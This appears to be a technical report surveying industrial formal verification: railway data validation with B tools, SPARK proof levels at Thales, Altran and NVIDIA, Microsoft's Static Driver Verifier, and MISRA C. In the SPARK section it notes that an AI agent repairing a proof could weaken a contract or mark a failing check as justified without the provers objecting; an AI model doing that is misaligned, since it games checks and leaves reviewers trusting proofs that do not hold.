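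The San Juan trial was also a blind test, since Siemens had already found the errors in the data by hand but did not tell the Düsseldorf team that there were any. When ProB reported four false formulas, the team at first suspected a bug in the tool, but ProB had found the same errors as Siemens.

| Project | What the tool checked | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| San Juan, Siemens with ProB | about 300 properties | 17 minutes at first, later under 1 minute |
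| Paris Line 1, one component, Siemens with ProB | 2,024 assertions | under 5 minutes |
| Paris Line 13 data, RATP's tool OVADO | 125 rules | 5 minutes |
| Mexico City, Toronto, São Paulo and Panama, Alstom's tool DTVT | up to 200 rules on up to 50,000 spreadsheet cells | about 10 minutes, including the report |

ProB found 12 problems in the Line 1 data, which Siemens corrected before delivery. On São Paulo's Line 4, which had more than 2,500 assertions, the team used ProB to settle a crucial property that neither Atelier B nor Siemens's engineers had been able to check. That work took a day because the B files contained syntax errors and inconsistent properties, and some operations needed too much memory. ProB also found errors there that Siemens's existing process had missed.

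Siemens then built a tool called RDV that prepares the files, runs ProB and collects the results. It cut the time for checking a project's data from two or three days to two or three hours, and specialists in B are needed only when a check fails. On the Algiers metro, each of the two sectors had 1,174 assertions, of which 10 were false in one sector and 12 in the other. At least one of the false assertions had been too complex for Atelier B to settle.

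These times exclude the work of writing the rules. ClearSy acknowledges this when it compares six months of human checking with a few minutes of computing, and Badeau and Doche-Petit report that preparation takes by far the most time. The time saved therefore depends on reusing the rules. Track data changes repeatedly during a project, for example when measurements replace design values, and a team can rerun the same rules after each change.

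### How rules carry over from line to line

RATP's first automated checker was a program of more than 300,000 lines of C++ built for Line 14. It was so specific that it was too hard to maintain or adapt, and RATP did not use it for any other line. OVADO reads the rules and the data separately, so engineers can change either without rewriting the tool.

Alstom started with generic rules shared by all its projects, then added rules and data files for each one. By 2020 it had used DTVT on more than 20 metro and tramway lines. ClearSy reported that its engineers had written more than 2,500 rules for various manufacturers and that SNCF would need another 2,500 to check signalling data on its main lines over the following ten years. These totals do not show how many new rules each line required. The Siemens figures do not show this either, because they count assertions in B files, and several files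 can contain assertions about the same kind of data.

Systerel's engineers defined `after` for any two positions on the network, so they could use it in many rules. They also described the track as sets of blocks and signals instead of copying the database's layout. If the database changes, engineers can often keep the same rules and adjust only the link between the database and this description.

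### Formats, ambiguous requirements and tool qualification

Each data format still needs its own extraction or conversion step. Siemens had to extract data from Ada programs for its trackside controllers and from text files for its on-board controllers. Systerel's system loaded its data as binary messages, so the engineers wrote a converter from binary to XML, a text format their tools could read. To check it, they independently developed a second converter that turned the XML back into binary, and confirmed that the result matched the original file.

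Rounding errors from integer division also caused problems, because B supports only integers. A rule that required two distances to be equal could fail on correct data. Systerel replaced some of these rules with ones that required the distances to differ by less than a small tolerance, and the safety department had to approve each tolerance.

Requirements that seem clear in words can also be incomplete. For example, "the distance between two points" is ambiguous if trains can take several routes between them, so Systerel defined the zone that a train can reach within a given distance. Most of ClearSy's rules fit on one page, but some run to ten because the original requirement combines many small steps or leaves many details implicit.

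A badly written rule can also pass when it should fail. One of Systerel's definitions was supposed to return a set of blocks but always returned the empty set. Every rule that began "for all blocks in this set" then passed, because there were no blocks to violate it. A second person already reviewed each rule, but this was not reliable enough for complex ones, so engineers added one to three tests with deliberately faulty data for those.

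Siemens also needed to qualify the checking tool. ProB had more than 40,000 lines of Prolog code alone. Siemens asked for a list of all modules that could make ProB wrongly accept a rule, complete test coverage of those modules and a validation report. The developers wrote more than 1,000 unit tests and checked ProB against over 500 mathematical laws, such as those for combining sets. This uncovered two errors in the commercial Prolog system on which ProB runs. ProB also evaluates each formula twice, once to show that it is true and once to show that its negation is false. Leuschel (2021) lists ProB as certified under EN 50128 for class T2, which covers tools that can miss an error but cannot put one into the running software.

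Another option is to check the data with two independent tools. RATP runs an evaluator called PredicateB first and then ProB. Systerel did much the same for data sets with several million integers. Each check took a few minutes, and the tools never contradicted each other. Using two tools protects against a bug in either one, but not against an error in the rule, since both tools apply the same rule.

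### Main lines and rules drafted by a language model

Most published projects on validating track data concern metros, but main lines that use the European Train Control System (ETCS) need it too. In 2019 a high-speed train running under ETCS near La Milesse in France passed through a switch at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100 km/h. French accident investigators then recommended using testing and formal proof tools to evaluate ETCS data validation.

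Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, describe ClearSy's attempt to write the rules faster with Claude, Anthropic's language model. They extracted 147 rules from four ETCS specification documents. Only 43 can be checked from a model of the track. The other 104 require more, such as a simulation of the equipment on the train or full decoding of track beacon messages. Claude had drafted 22 of the 43, plus 60 rules for engineering practice and data consistency.

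ClearSy ran 42 of these 82 rules on a data set with deliberate errors. Seven rules failed, each because of a planted error, and 28 passed. The other seven had no relevant data, which the tool reports as a separate result. This would help to expose a mistake like Systerel's empty set. The run took about five minutes. ClearSy had run only three rules on one of its three regular simulator databases, which held six beacons. It had not run any on data from an operating line.

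Claude's mistakes included confusing the distance along one stretch of track with the distance along the whole network. ClearSy's main example of a safeguard working is that the ETCS simulator rejected a scenario file written by Claude. But the file lacked the digital fingerprints that the simulator requires, so the incident is little evidence of whether the process would catch a wrong safety rule. If a rule is too weak, the solver will pass bad data. ClearSy relies on human reviewers to prevent this, and it has not published how many of Claude's drafts they rejected.

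## How users of SPARK choose how much to prove

SPARK is a subset of Ada, a programming language for long-lived critical systems, and comes with a tool that checks code by deductive verification. Unlike Line 14's engineers, who derived their code from a mathematical specification, SPARK users can start from an ordinary Ada program and decide how much to prove about each part. Some prove only that the code has no run-time errors. Others prove that it does everything its specification requires, which can take several times as much proof text as program text. AdaCore, which sells the tool, and the French defence and electronics company Thales have divided these options into five levels.

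### A procedure, its contract and its formulas

Chapman, Dross and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness*, write as members of the SPARK development team. One of their examples sets part of a table to zero:

```
procedure Set_Range_To_Zero (T : in out Table; From, To : Index)
with
   Pre  => From in T'Range and To in T'Range,
   Post => T = (T'Old with delta From .. To => 0)
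is
begin
   for J in From .. To loop
      T (J) := 0;
      pragma Loop_Invariant (Is_Range_Zero (T, From, J));
   end loop;
end Set_Range_To_Zero;
```

The precondition requires From and To to be valid positions in the table. The postcondition is that the table equals its old value except that positions From to To hold 0. The loop invariant is that positions From to J hold 0 after each pass.

The SPARK tool, GNATprove, turns this text into formulas called verification conditions. If the table's positions run from 1 to n, the main ones amount to the following:

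- If From and To lie between 1 and n, and J lies between From and To, then J lies between 1 and n. The write to T(J) therefore stays inside the table.
- After the first pass, position From holds 0.
- If positions From to J hold 0 and the next pass sets position J + 1 to 0, then positions From to J + 1 hold 0.
- When the loop ends, positions From to To hold 0 and every other position has its old value.

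The first formula would exist even without a postcondition, because Ada forbids writing outside an array. The last formula depends on the loop leaving the rest of the table unchanged. GNATprove infers this automatically here, but in harder loops the programmer must add it to the invariant, and programmers often forget.

GNATprove sends the formulas to several automatic provers. More than one prover can handle most formulas, but a small percentage typically depend on a single prover. On a large project, that percentage amounts to hundreds or thousands of formulas.

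Since a redesign in 2014, programmers have written SPARK contracts in Ada itself, so a compiler can also turn them into checks that run during tests. A team can therefore prove one part of a program and test another part against contracts in the same language.

### The five levels

| Level | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code follows SPARK's rules; for example, its functions have no side effects | Rewriting code, especially code with many pointers |
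| Bronze | The program never reads a variable before setting it, and data flows between variables as intended | Dealing with false alarms on the first pass |
| Silver | The program has no run-time errors | Preconditions and loop invariants where the provers need them |
| Gold | Selected properties hold, for example that a lift never moves with its doors open | Contracts for those properties, and more help for the provers |
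| Platinum | The program does everything its full specification requires | Complete contracts, and often more proof code than program code |

Each level includes the guarantees of the levels below it. AdaCore and Thales' *Implementation Guidance for the Adoption of SPARK* (2018) recommends Bronze for as much of the code as possible, Silver as the default for critical software, and Gold only for code with key safety or security properties. It treats Stone as a step towards the other levels and advises newcomers against Platinum.

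Bronze relies on flow analysis, which follows the paths through a program but ignores the values of its variables. It raises a false alarm on this code:

```
if X < C then  X1 := 0;   end if;
if X < C then  X2 := X1;  end if;
```

The program checks the same condition before setting X1 and before reading it, so it reads X1 only if it has already set it. Flow analysis does not compare the two checks, so it warns that X1 may have no value. The engineer can rewrite the code or attach a written justification, which GNATprove accepts without proof. AdaCore and Thales advise against changing code just to get fewer messages.

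Early users had little choice but to stop at about this level. The Eurofighter Typhoon programme chose SPARK for its most critical software in the early 1990s, but at first used only the language rules and flow analysis because the provers and computers of the time were too limited.

Silver and Gold use the same tool settings but differ in the contracts that engineers write. Chapman, Dross and colleagues consider Silver a relatively small extra investment over Bronze. Silver can also make programs faster, because once a team has proved that a program has no run-time errors, it can switch off Ada's run-time checks. SPARKNaCl, a SPARK version of the cryptographic library TweetNaCl, computes a digital signature more than three times as fast as the original on one type of processor. Some of that gain came from code changes prompted by the proof work.

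Platinum takes more work because programmers have to guide the provers more. They do this by writing ghost code, which is used only for the proof and is left out of the finished program by the compiler. A fully proved sorting algorithm needed as much ghost code as ordinary code. A library for red-black trees, a data structure for fast searching, needed five times as much ghost code as ordinary code, plus contracts twice the size of the ordinary code.

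Altran UK, an engineering company that took over SPARK's original developers, chooses how much to prove based on the software's safety integrity level (SIL). *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder* (Dross, Foliard and colleagues, 2019) reports that Silver is Altran's default at every level. At SIL 3 and 4, the company may go on to Gold or Platinum, depending on what other methods already verify. At SIL 1 and 2, it considers Gold for properties that are easy to prove and hard to test, but almost never Platinum. Below SIL 1, it sometimes accepts Bronze.

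Altran was also trying a cheaper alternative to Platinum. Its engineers proved the absence of run-time errors and wrote contracts specifying what the code should do, but tested those contracts on randomly generated inputs instead of proving them. With this approach, they didn't have to work out the expected result of each test by hand.

### What the levels cost at Thales

The levels came out of trials that Thales ran with AdaCore's support in 2016 and 2017. The engineers knew Ada but not formal methods. Dross and colleagues, who include staff of both companies, describe six cases:

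| Code | Level | Effort | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence program, about 300,000 lines | Stone, unfinished | More than the 5 person-days planned | Pointers and the size of the code |
| Numerical procedure, under 10 lines | Gold, not reached | About ten times as long as setting up a test | An incorrect contract |
| Code generator, with 2,000 lines of support code and 21,000 generated lines | Gold for one property | Under half a person-day for a few hundred lines up to Silver, then 2 person-days | Loop invariants and intermediate steps for the provers |
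| Control program, 7,000 of 70,000 lines | Gold | Under 2 person-days | None of note |
| Cryptographic interface, ported from C | Gold | Part of a six-month internship | Pointers and functions with side effects |
| Similar interface, written in Ada | Gold, with 90% of the code proved automatically | Part of the same internship | Loop invariants, inheritance and global variables |

SPARK excluded pointers until 2019 because two pointers can refer to the same memory, so changing one variable can silently change another. It now allows them if only one variable at a time can change the data, a rule that the language Rust made popular.

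The numerical procedure updates a time using two counts, F and P, and a time step d. Its first contract required the new time to be later than the old one whenever F is above 0. This is false for very large times, because floating-point numbers have limited precision. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 equals 100,000,000. The engineers weakened the requirement to "not earlier", but the provers still couldn't prove it, because it was also false. Apart from rounding, the procedure adds d·(F − P/2) to the time, so with F = 1 and P = 10 the time goes back by 4d. The contract needed a precondition relating F to P.

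Thales decided not to pursue Gold for numerical code in the near future. One engineer's attempt at one procedure is weak evidence for that policy, and the failed proof did reveal that the contract was wrong. But the engineer had needed less than an hour to set up a test, and the contract was as long and complex as the code.

The control program was much easier to verify, although it was several hundred times longer. Its safety properties concerned which state the system could enter next, and the provers needed no loop invariants or intermediate steps. The effort needed to reach Gold therefore seems to depend more on the property being proved than on the amount of code. The effort figures may make the method look easier than it is, because one of Thales's two studies used 20 days of consulting.

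Thales had used the code generator on many projects over fifteen years and relied on that record and a limited set of tests. The attempt at Gold still led the engineers to remove a hard-to-trigger weakness related to buffer overflow. Thales planned to include the changes in the generator's next release.

### Altran UK and the air traffic control tools

Altran's iFACTS is a large system verified at the Silver level. It predicts aircraft paths and helps British air traffic controllers detect conflicts between them. NATS, which runs the air traffic control service, introduced it in November 2011 at its Swanwick centre, where it replaced paper flight strips.

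Roderick Chapman, who worked on SPARK at Altran, wrote on a system safety mailing list that one operational version of a program had 250,000 lines and yielded 152,927 verification conditions (Chapman 2015, *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 5*). A full proof took three hours on a 16-core server that cost about £2,000. Rerunning the proof after a small change took about 15 minutes on average, because the tool reused earlier results, so developers did this before they committed any change.

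The provers proved 151,026 of the formulas, or 98.76 percent, automatically. Chapman (2015), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 16*, adds that they proved another 1,701 after engineers supplied lemmas, which are extra rules of inference, and that people reviewed and accepted the last 200. Those 200 depend on human judgement, as does any lemma that the engineers reviewed but did not prove. Atelier B proved a smaller share of Line 14's formulas automatically, but Line 14's engineers had to prove what the program did, not just that it was free of run-time errors.

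Altran did not record how long developers spent on the lemmas and reviews, because they did them as part of their normal work. The iFACTS figures therefore show that computing time was no obstacle at this size, but not how much labour the proof required.

An older Altran project shows how much the computing time for proof has fallen. SHOLIS, which the company began coding in 1995, helps naval crews operate helicopters safely from ships. Its most critical part reached Platinum and the rest Silver. According to a paper Chapman co-wrote, quoted by Grazebrook (2016) in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32*, the original proof took weeks and left 2,200 formulas for people to deal with, whereas a quad-core computer from about 2013 took 11 minutes and left 440. Grazebrook, who wrote from an Airbus address, objected that this comparison omits the human effort needed to produce a given amount of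 working software, which is the most time-consuming part.

Customers can also choose different levels for the same product. The slides *Levels of Software Assurance in SPARK* (2017) list the C-130J transport aircraft at Bronze for its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, and at Gold for the Royal Air Force and BAE Systems.

Dross and colleagues say that Altran's approach produces far fewer defects than other processes for critical software. They give no defect count for iFACTS or any other project, so the claim rests largely on the word of the people who developed and sold the method.

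Even its advocates concede that the method has not spread widely. White, Matthews and Chapman (2017) conclude in *Formal verification* that, despite twenty years of successful projects at Altran, the impact of formal techniques "remains within an industrial niche". The paper on Thales, which Matthews also co-wrote, gives some reasons. Established companies are slow to accept unfamiliar methods, and the initial effort is obvious while the later savings are hard to estimate. Companies that learn to use formal methods tend to keep their guidance confidential because they regard it as a competitive advantage. AdaCore and Thales published theirs partly to fill this gap.

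### NVIDIA's firmware

NVIDIA adopted SPARK for security. Its security team wanted to know when a piece of code was finished, which they could not learn from testing, and asked whether the company could stop using C. AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, a case study with statements from named NVIDIA staff, describes a trial in which a small team converted nearly all the code of two applications from C to SPARK over the last quarter of 2018. One application was the root of trust for several security processors, the code on which the security of their other software depends.

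NVIDIA had five developers trained in SPARK at the end of the trial and more than fifty by the second quarter of 2022. Their uses for it include firmware that starts a graphics processor and checks that its software is authentic. Most teams aim for Silver on small, critical pieces of code, and some go further. Cameron Buschardt, who designs an embedded operating system, needed to prove that critical parts of his code match a model. He called his first attempts on non-trivial algorithms "disastrous" but later became an advocate. He compared his SPARK modules with equivalent ones in C and found nearly identical machine code and no loss of speed.

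Several claims about cost come from these sources:

- The trial team judged that better security and more efficient verification offset the cost of training and learning the tools.
- James Xu, a manager of graphics processor security, had expected development to take twice as long as in C. He said the real delay was "a minor annoyance" if teams applied SPARK to small, well-isolated pieces of code.
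- NVIDIA's *Maximum Security Vision* mentions savings of nearly 40 percent in cost and time for industries such as aerospace and cars. The figure comes from the consultancy VDC Research, and NVIDIA does not present it as a measurement of its own projects.

The first two are judgements by people who ran the projects. They appear in a document AdaCore uses to sell its product, and neither includes figures for hours or budgets. They are still useful evidence that a large company outside aviation and rail found the cost acceptable for selected code. Because of Xu's condition, we can't conclude that NVIDIA could rewrite all its software at the same modest cost.

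NVIDIA has since applied the levels to car software. It wrote the first version of its public development process with AdaCore, and the German certification company TÜV SÜD reviewed it. The process classifies code under the same names, from Stone to Platinum.

### When a proof stops working

A finished proof can fail later even if nobody changes the program. An automatic prover searches for a proof within a time limit, using heuristics to decide what to try first. When its developers change those heuristics, the new version may prove some formulas faster but run out of time on others that the old version could prove.

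Proofs at the highest levels are the most vulnerable to the failure of a single prover. Chapman, Dross and colleagues explain that when a proof needs a lot of ghost code, often only one prover can handle each formula. If that prover fails, users have to repair the proof by hand. A team that reruns its proof every day, as the iFACTS developers did, at least discovers such failures early.

Quentin Ochem, AdaCore's chief product officer, had not touched one of his proofs for seven years, and it no longer passed with the latest prover. The proof covered operations that move data safely between areas of memory. Ochem knew how to repair it by running the tool, finding the failing checks, giving the prover more time, and adding or adjusting assertions to guide it. He estimated that this would take several days and kept putting it off.

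In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) reports that he gave the repair to an AI agent, along with the code, the tools and a blog post he had written about the original proof. After some discussion of strategy and a few hints, the agent finished in about an hour. He then asked it to make the proof easier to run, and it cut the provers' time limit from 600 seconds to 120. Running the provers, not the AI model, took most of the time.

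This is a single success reported by an executive whose company sells the tool. The conditions were also favourable, because the code was correct and already contained much of the reasoning. Ochem did not do the same repair by hand, so the saving of several days is his estimate.

The provers would reject a false assertion from the agent, but not a weakened contract or a failing check that the agent had marked as justified, so a reviewer must look for both. Ochem published the agent's changes, so others can review them.

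## Driver rules that Microsoft checked before release

Microsoft wrote one set of rules for everyone who develops Windows drivers, whereas SPARK users write contracts for their own code. Drivers are the programs through which an operating system controls devices such as disks and printer ports. Microsoft's tool, Static Driver Verifier (SDV), checks a driver against these rules using only its source code and build script. Microsoft required its own drivers to pass SDV before shipping with Windows 7. It has since stopped supporting SDV and now requires most outside developers to run CodeQL, which gives weaker guarantees.

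### Why drivers suited model checking

Many drivers run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole computer. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) cites an estimate that driver bugs caused 85 percent of system crashes in Windows XP. Microsoft did not write all of these drivers. Hardware makers supply their own, and virus scanners and performance monitors often run as drivers too.

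Tests often miss these bugs. A driver that misuses a kernel function rarely fails at once, and the crash comes later, far from its cause. Other bugs appear only in rare situations. For example, the parallel port driver in Windows XP could mark the same request as finished twice. Windows may reuse the request's memory after the first time, so the second can damage unrelated data. This happened only if the driver was closing a request just as the user removed the port, for instance by undocking a laptop. Code reviews and extensive testing missed the bug, which SDV later found.

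SLAM, the model checker inside SDV, began in early 2000, according to *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004). It was meant to check automatically that a C program uses an external library correctly. Drivers suited it because they are fairly small, averaging 12,000 lines in a sample of 126. They also share an interface, so Microsoft could write a rule once and check it on thousands of drivers.

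The rules also depend on very little of a driver's data. SDV checks only whether a driver calls kernel functions correctly, not whether it makes its device work. In the 2006 trials, SLAM needed to track only eight true-or-false facts on average at each point in a driver.

### Checking the lock rule step by step

A spin lock stops two parts of the kernel from changing the same data at the same time. A driver must acquire the lock and release it in strict alternation. Microsoft writes the rule as a state machine, in a C-like language called SLIC:

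| Current state | Driver acquires the lock | Driver releases the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | state becomes Locked | violation |
| Locked | violation | state becomes Unlocked |

Ball, Levin and Rajamani (2011), in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, explain the method with a driver function that, in simplified form, looks like this:

```
if (x > 0)  acquire(lock);
n = n + 1;
if (x > 0)  release(lock);
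```

The function obeys the rule because it makes either both calls or neither. To prove this, SLAM first adds the state machine to the driver's code, so that any violation leads to a call to a function named `error`. It then has to show that no run of the combined program reaches that call.

Next, SLAM builds an abstraction of the program, a simplified copy in which every variable is either true or false. The first copy has a single variable, `locked`, which comes from the rule:

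```
if (*)  { if (locked) error();   locked = true;  }
skip;
if (*)  { if (!locked) error();  locked = false; }
```

The asterisk means that the program may take either branch. The copy leaves out x and n because the rule does not mention them. Ball and his co-authors estimated in 2006 that, for this rule, a driver of 100,000 lines would shrink to about 200,000 states, or two per line. A model checker can search that many states completely.

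The search finds a violation in which the program skips the first branch, takes the second, and releases a lock it never acquired. But the copy allows more runs than the driver does, so SLAM must test whether the driver can follow this path. It collects the conditions along the path and passes them to an automatic prover. Here, x > 0 would have to be false at the first test and true at the second, although x does not change in between. This is impossible, so the violation is a false alarm.

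SLAM then refines the copy by adding a variable b for the condition that caused the contradiction, x > 0:

```
if (b)  { if (locked) error();   locked = true;  }
skip;
if (b)  { if (!locked) error();  locked = false; }
```

Since b has the same value at both tests, a new search finds no way to reach `error`. Every run of the driver is also a run of the copy, so the driver obeys the rule.

If the middle line were x = x + 1, the path in the first search would be real, because x = 0 fails the first test and passes the second. SLAM would then show the developer that path through the source code in a display much like a debugger's.

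Researchers call this method counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Astrée's designers studied false alarms and improved their analyser by hand, whereas SLAM refines its abstraction automatically for each driver and rule. SLAM may never finish, because a program can have infinitely many states and each round may produce another false path. SDV therefore sets a time limit. In the 2006 trials, checks that used the model checker and reached a definite result took 5.6 rounds on average, with a median of two.

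### Writing the rules and a model of Windows

A driver is incomplete without Windows, since each calls the other's functions. SDV could not analyse all of Windows with every driver, so the team wrote a small model of Windows in C. One part of the model calls the driver in the ways Windows might. The other part consists of stubs for the kernel functions that a driver uses. One stub, for a function that reserves hardware for a data transfer, only returns either "success" or "insufficient resources". SLAM explores both cases, so it covers failures that a tester would find hard to provoke.

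The first 60 or so rules took more than three years to develop. Ball, Levin and Rajamani recall a senior manager saying, "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." The team took each rule from the documentation, checked real drivers against it and revised it whenever it flagged correct code. Even kernel experts disagreed about what the rules should be for power management and for devices that users can plug in while the computer is running.

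In 2007 the team wrote guidelines and handed rule writing to two software engineers with no background in formal verification. Summer interns later wrote rules too, and every intern's rules found real bugs. SDV 2.0, which Microsoft released with Windows 7 in 2009, had more than 210 rules for three driver interfaces, only 60 of them written by verification experts. By 2011 the total had passed 470.

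Some of the new rules were for new interfaces. SDV's first rules covered the Windows Driver Model (WDM), which was already old when the team started. Microsoft wrote the rules for the newer and simpler Kernel-Mode Driver Framework (KMDF) while it was still designing that interface. If a rule was awkward to express, the designers tried to change the interface to make it easier to verify. Microsoft could do this because it controlled both the rules and the interface.

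### False alarms and unfinished checks

In the 2006 trials, SDV reported 206 defects in the 126 WDM drivers. The team investigated 65 of them with the drivers' developers and found that 12 (18 percent) were false alarms. The usual causes were mistakes in the rules or in the model of Windows. A separate run of 64 rules on 26 sample drivers produced 1,664 checks, of which 64 exceeded the 33-minute limit and another 26 failed for other reasons.

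Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2010), in *SLAM2*, compare two later releases. They also ran the newer release with the old SLAM engine, which helps to separate the effect of the engine from that of the rules and the model:

| Measure | SDV 1.6, old engine | SDV 2.0, old engine | SDV 2.0, new engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDM rules in the test | 68 | 83 | 83 |
| WDM false alarms among reported defects | 31 of 157 (19.7%) | 51 of 564 (9.0%) | 2 of 512 (0.4%) |
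| WDM checks without a useful result | 285 of 4,692 (6.1%) | 123 of 5,727 (2.1%) | 187 of 5,727 (3.3%) |
| KMDF rules in the test | 61 | 102 | 102 |
| KMDF false alarms among reported defects | 75 of 300 (25%) | 0 of 271 | 0 of 271 |
| KMDF checks without a useful result | 31 of 3,111 (1.0%) | 2 of 5,202 (0.04%) | 2 of 5,202 (0.04%) |

Better rules and a better model of Windows eliminated the false alarms for KMDF, since they disappeared even with the old engine. The false alarm rate for WDM fell by about half before the engine changed, and the new engine then removed nearly all the remaining false alarms.

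The 0.4 percent rate of false reports probably understates the rate in ordinary use, because some of the test drivers had deliberately inserted bugs, which raise the share of true reports. For the same release, the 2011 retrospective gives rates of 10 percent for WDM drivers and 2 percent for drivers using the newer framework, but it does not specify which drivers these figures cover.

The 2010 paper's headline claim, that false alarms for WDM fell from 25.7 percent to under 4 percent, counts checks without a useful result as false alarms. The first figure appears to add 19.7 percent of reported defects to 6 percent of all checks, which are shares of different totals. As a share of all checks, the two kinds of failure together fell from 6.7 to 3.3 percent.

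The new engine left more WDM checks unfinished than the old one did on the same rules. In 64 checks, the old engine reported a pass and the new one ran out of time or memory. Ball and his co-authors explain that the old engine had a fault that let it pass some drivers without a valid proof. They had strong evidence that this fault caused the 64 passes, but did not investigate each case. A tool can therefore leave fewer checks unfinished because it is passing code it should not.

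SDV can pass a faulty driver even if its engine is correct. It assumes that the driver has no stray pointers that overwrite unrelated memory. It analyses one thread at a time, so it misses errors that occur only when several threads interact. In 2006 it also treated integers as unlimited in size, so it could miss errors caused by overflow.

During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft ran SDV after all its other tools and still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers, including sample drivers for outside developers. It fixed all the bugs SDV found in its own drivers. Ball, Levin and Rajamani had no reliable data on the bugs SDV found in other companies' drivers, so the published results don't show how much SDV helped with those drivers.

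### The cost of checking every driver against every rule

SDV checks each rule on each driver separately. The 2011 retrospective describes a run of 80 rules on 100 drivers, which had 450,000 lines in total. The 8,000 checks took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, or roughly 1.8 core-minutes per check. More than 97 percent gave a useful result within the 20-minute limit.

More rules and longer time limits made this harder. By 2016 a WDM driver had to be checked against about 200 rules, each taking up to 50 minutes, so running them one after another could take up to 167 hours. Kumar, Bansal and Lichtenberg feared in *Static Analysis Using the Cloud* (2016) that such delays would make developers give up on the tool.

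The checks do not depend on each other, so they can run at the same time on different machines. Microsoft's CloudSDV compiles the driver on the developer's machine, prepares a file for each rule and puts the checks in a queue in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Up to 200 workers take checks from the queue and send back the results. Kumar and his co-authors compared this with running everything on one machine with 64 logical cores:

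| Drivers | Checks | One machine | 20 workers | 100 workers | 200 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 small | 192 | 0 h 55 min | 0 h 58 min | 0 h 59 min | 0 h 56 min |
| 1 large | 192 | 1 h 56 min | 2 h 9 min | 1 h 57 min | 1 h 56 min |
| 28 | 5,040 | 27 h 26 min | 8 h 11 min | 2 h 20 min | 2 h 8 min |
| 91 | 16,380 | 101 h 6 min | 18 h 19 min | 5 h 10 min | 4 h 31 min |

The cloud made the largest run about 22 times faster but did not save time for a developer checking one driver. Compiling the driver and preparing the 192 files took most of the time in that case, and both steps still ran on the developer's machine. This local work is also why doubling the workers from 100 to 200 helped so little.

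The extra workers may not fully explain why the large runs were faster. CloudSDV prepared several drivers at once, whereas Microsoft's earlier test system handled one at a time. If the single machine also worked through the drivers in turn, at nearly 55 minutes of preparation each, preparing 91 drivers would take about 83 hours. A team that wants to check many programs before each release should also look for ways to speed up preparation.

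### From Microsoft's own release gate to driver certification

Ball and colleagues credit the low false alarm rate for Microsoft's decision to require its own Windows 7 drivers to pass SDV before release. A required check that often rejects correct code would delay releases for no benefit. Microsoft set this requirement itself and had no regulator to satisfy.

Microsoft checks other companies' drivers through certification under the Windows Hardware Compatibility Program. One of the program's tests, the Static Tools Logo Test, reads a log of analysis results that the vendor produces from the driver's source code. SDV became one of the tools used for this test, and Microsoft says it will maintain support for SDV on older products. In a driver developers' forum thread, *Static Driver Verifier catches nothing in SDV-FailDriver-WDM sample Visual Studio 2019*, one developer wrote that the certification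 kit seemed to require SDV logs. Neither source makes clear whether an outside driver had to pass every SDV rule or whether the vendor only had to submit a log.

SDV is no longer part of certification for current versions of Windows. Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier* page states that the company no longer supports the tool and has left it out of its driver development kits since Windows 11 version 24H2. Developers can still run SDV from an older kit. Vendors must now use CodeQL, a code analysis tool from GitHub, for all kernel-mode drivers except graphics drivers.

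CodeQL builds a database from a program as it compiles, and developers run queries on the database to find faulty code. Microsoft's *Run CodeQL Analysis on Windows Driver Code* describes two sets of queries for certification. Vendors must run all the queries in the "must-run" set and submit the results. A driver fails certification if any query in the "must-fix" subset reports a defect. Defects reported by the other queries do not block certification, because some may be false alarms.

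Microsoft selected the must-fix queries because they produced almost no false alarms in its tests. It does not claim that they find every violation, so CodeQL is a bug finder here, not a sound analyser. In the lock example, a query that ignores the two conditions on x would raise a false alarm. A query that skips any lock call inside a condition would avoid the false alarm but miss the real bug when x changes between the two conditions. SLAM can distinguish the two versions because it checks whether each path is possible.

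Microsoft says it requires CodeQL because it wants certified drivers to meet high security standards and wants to give hardware companies a tool that its own security engineers actively develop. It also says that developers can easily write new queries. These reasons do not directly explain why Microsoft dropped SDV.

A likely reason is that models of Windows took a lot of work to write. Lahiri, Lal and colleagues report in *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier* that SDV was difficult to extend to new classes of drivers, because each class needed its own model, and to memory corruption, a common source of security flaws. Without suitable models, SDV could produce false alarms, and writing those models was the same kind of work that had taken the original team years.

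## How rule sets and alarms grow with MISRA C, Coverity and Infer

Unlike the driver rules Microsoft wrote for one operating system, MISRA C is a rule set for the C language itself. Makers of cars, trains, aircraft and medical devices use it, and it has grown from 127 rules in 1998 to more than 220 guidelines. A larger rule set or a better tool usually means more alarms in code that already works. The developers of two bug finders, Coverity and Facebook's Infer, have reported that many programmers ignored alarms, including true ones, when too many were false or when they arrived at the wrong time.

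### Why the C language needs extra rules

The C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, which lets a compiler use the fastest instruction that each processor offers. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2018), in *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development*, give this example:

```
uint32_t i = 1;
i = i << 32;
```

The second line shifts a 32-bit number 32 places to the left. Intel's PC processors since the 286 use only the lowest five bits of the shift count. In the number 32 those bits are all zero, so the processor shifts nothing and i stays 1. Some other processors shift the only 1 bit out of the number and give 0. The C standard allows any result, so a program that relies on a particular result may fail on a different processor or with a different compiler.

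MISRA, originally the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, began in 1990 as part of a British government programme. Its 1994 guidelines for vehicle software recommended using a restricted part of a programming language. Ford and Land Rover were each writing such rules for C at the time, and the first edition of MISRA C merged the two sets. Bagnara and his co-authors have inside knowledge of the standard but also a commercial interest in it, because their company, BUGSENG, sells a MISRA checker.

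### From 127 rules to more than 220 guidelines

Since the 2012 edition, MISRA C has consisted of rules and directives. Whether code complies with a rule depends only on the source code and the compiler, but compliance with a directive also depends on other information, such as design documents. One directive requires developers to document all use of assembly language (HORIBA MIRA, 2020).

The counts from 2004 onwards come from Perforce's *Achieve Uncompromising Safety and Reliability with MISRA®*, a guide by another vendor of checking tools:

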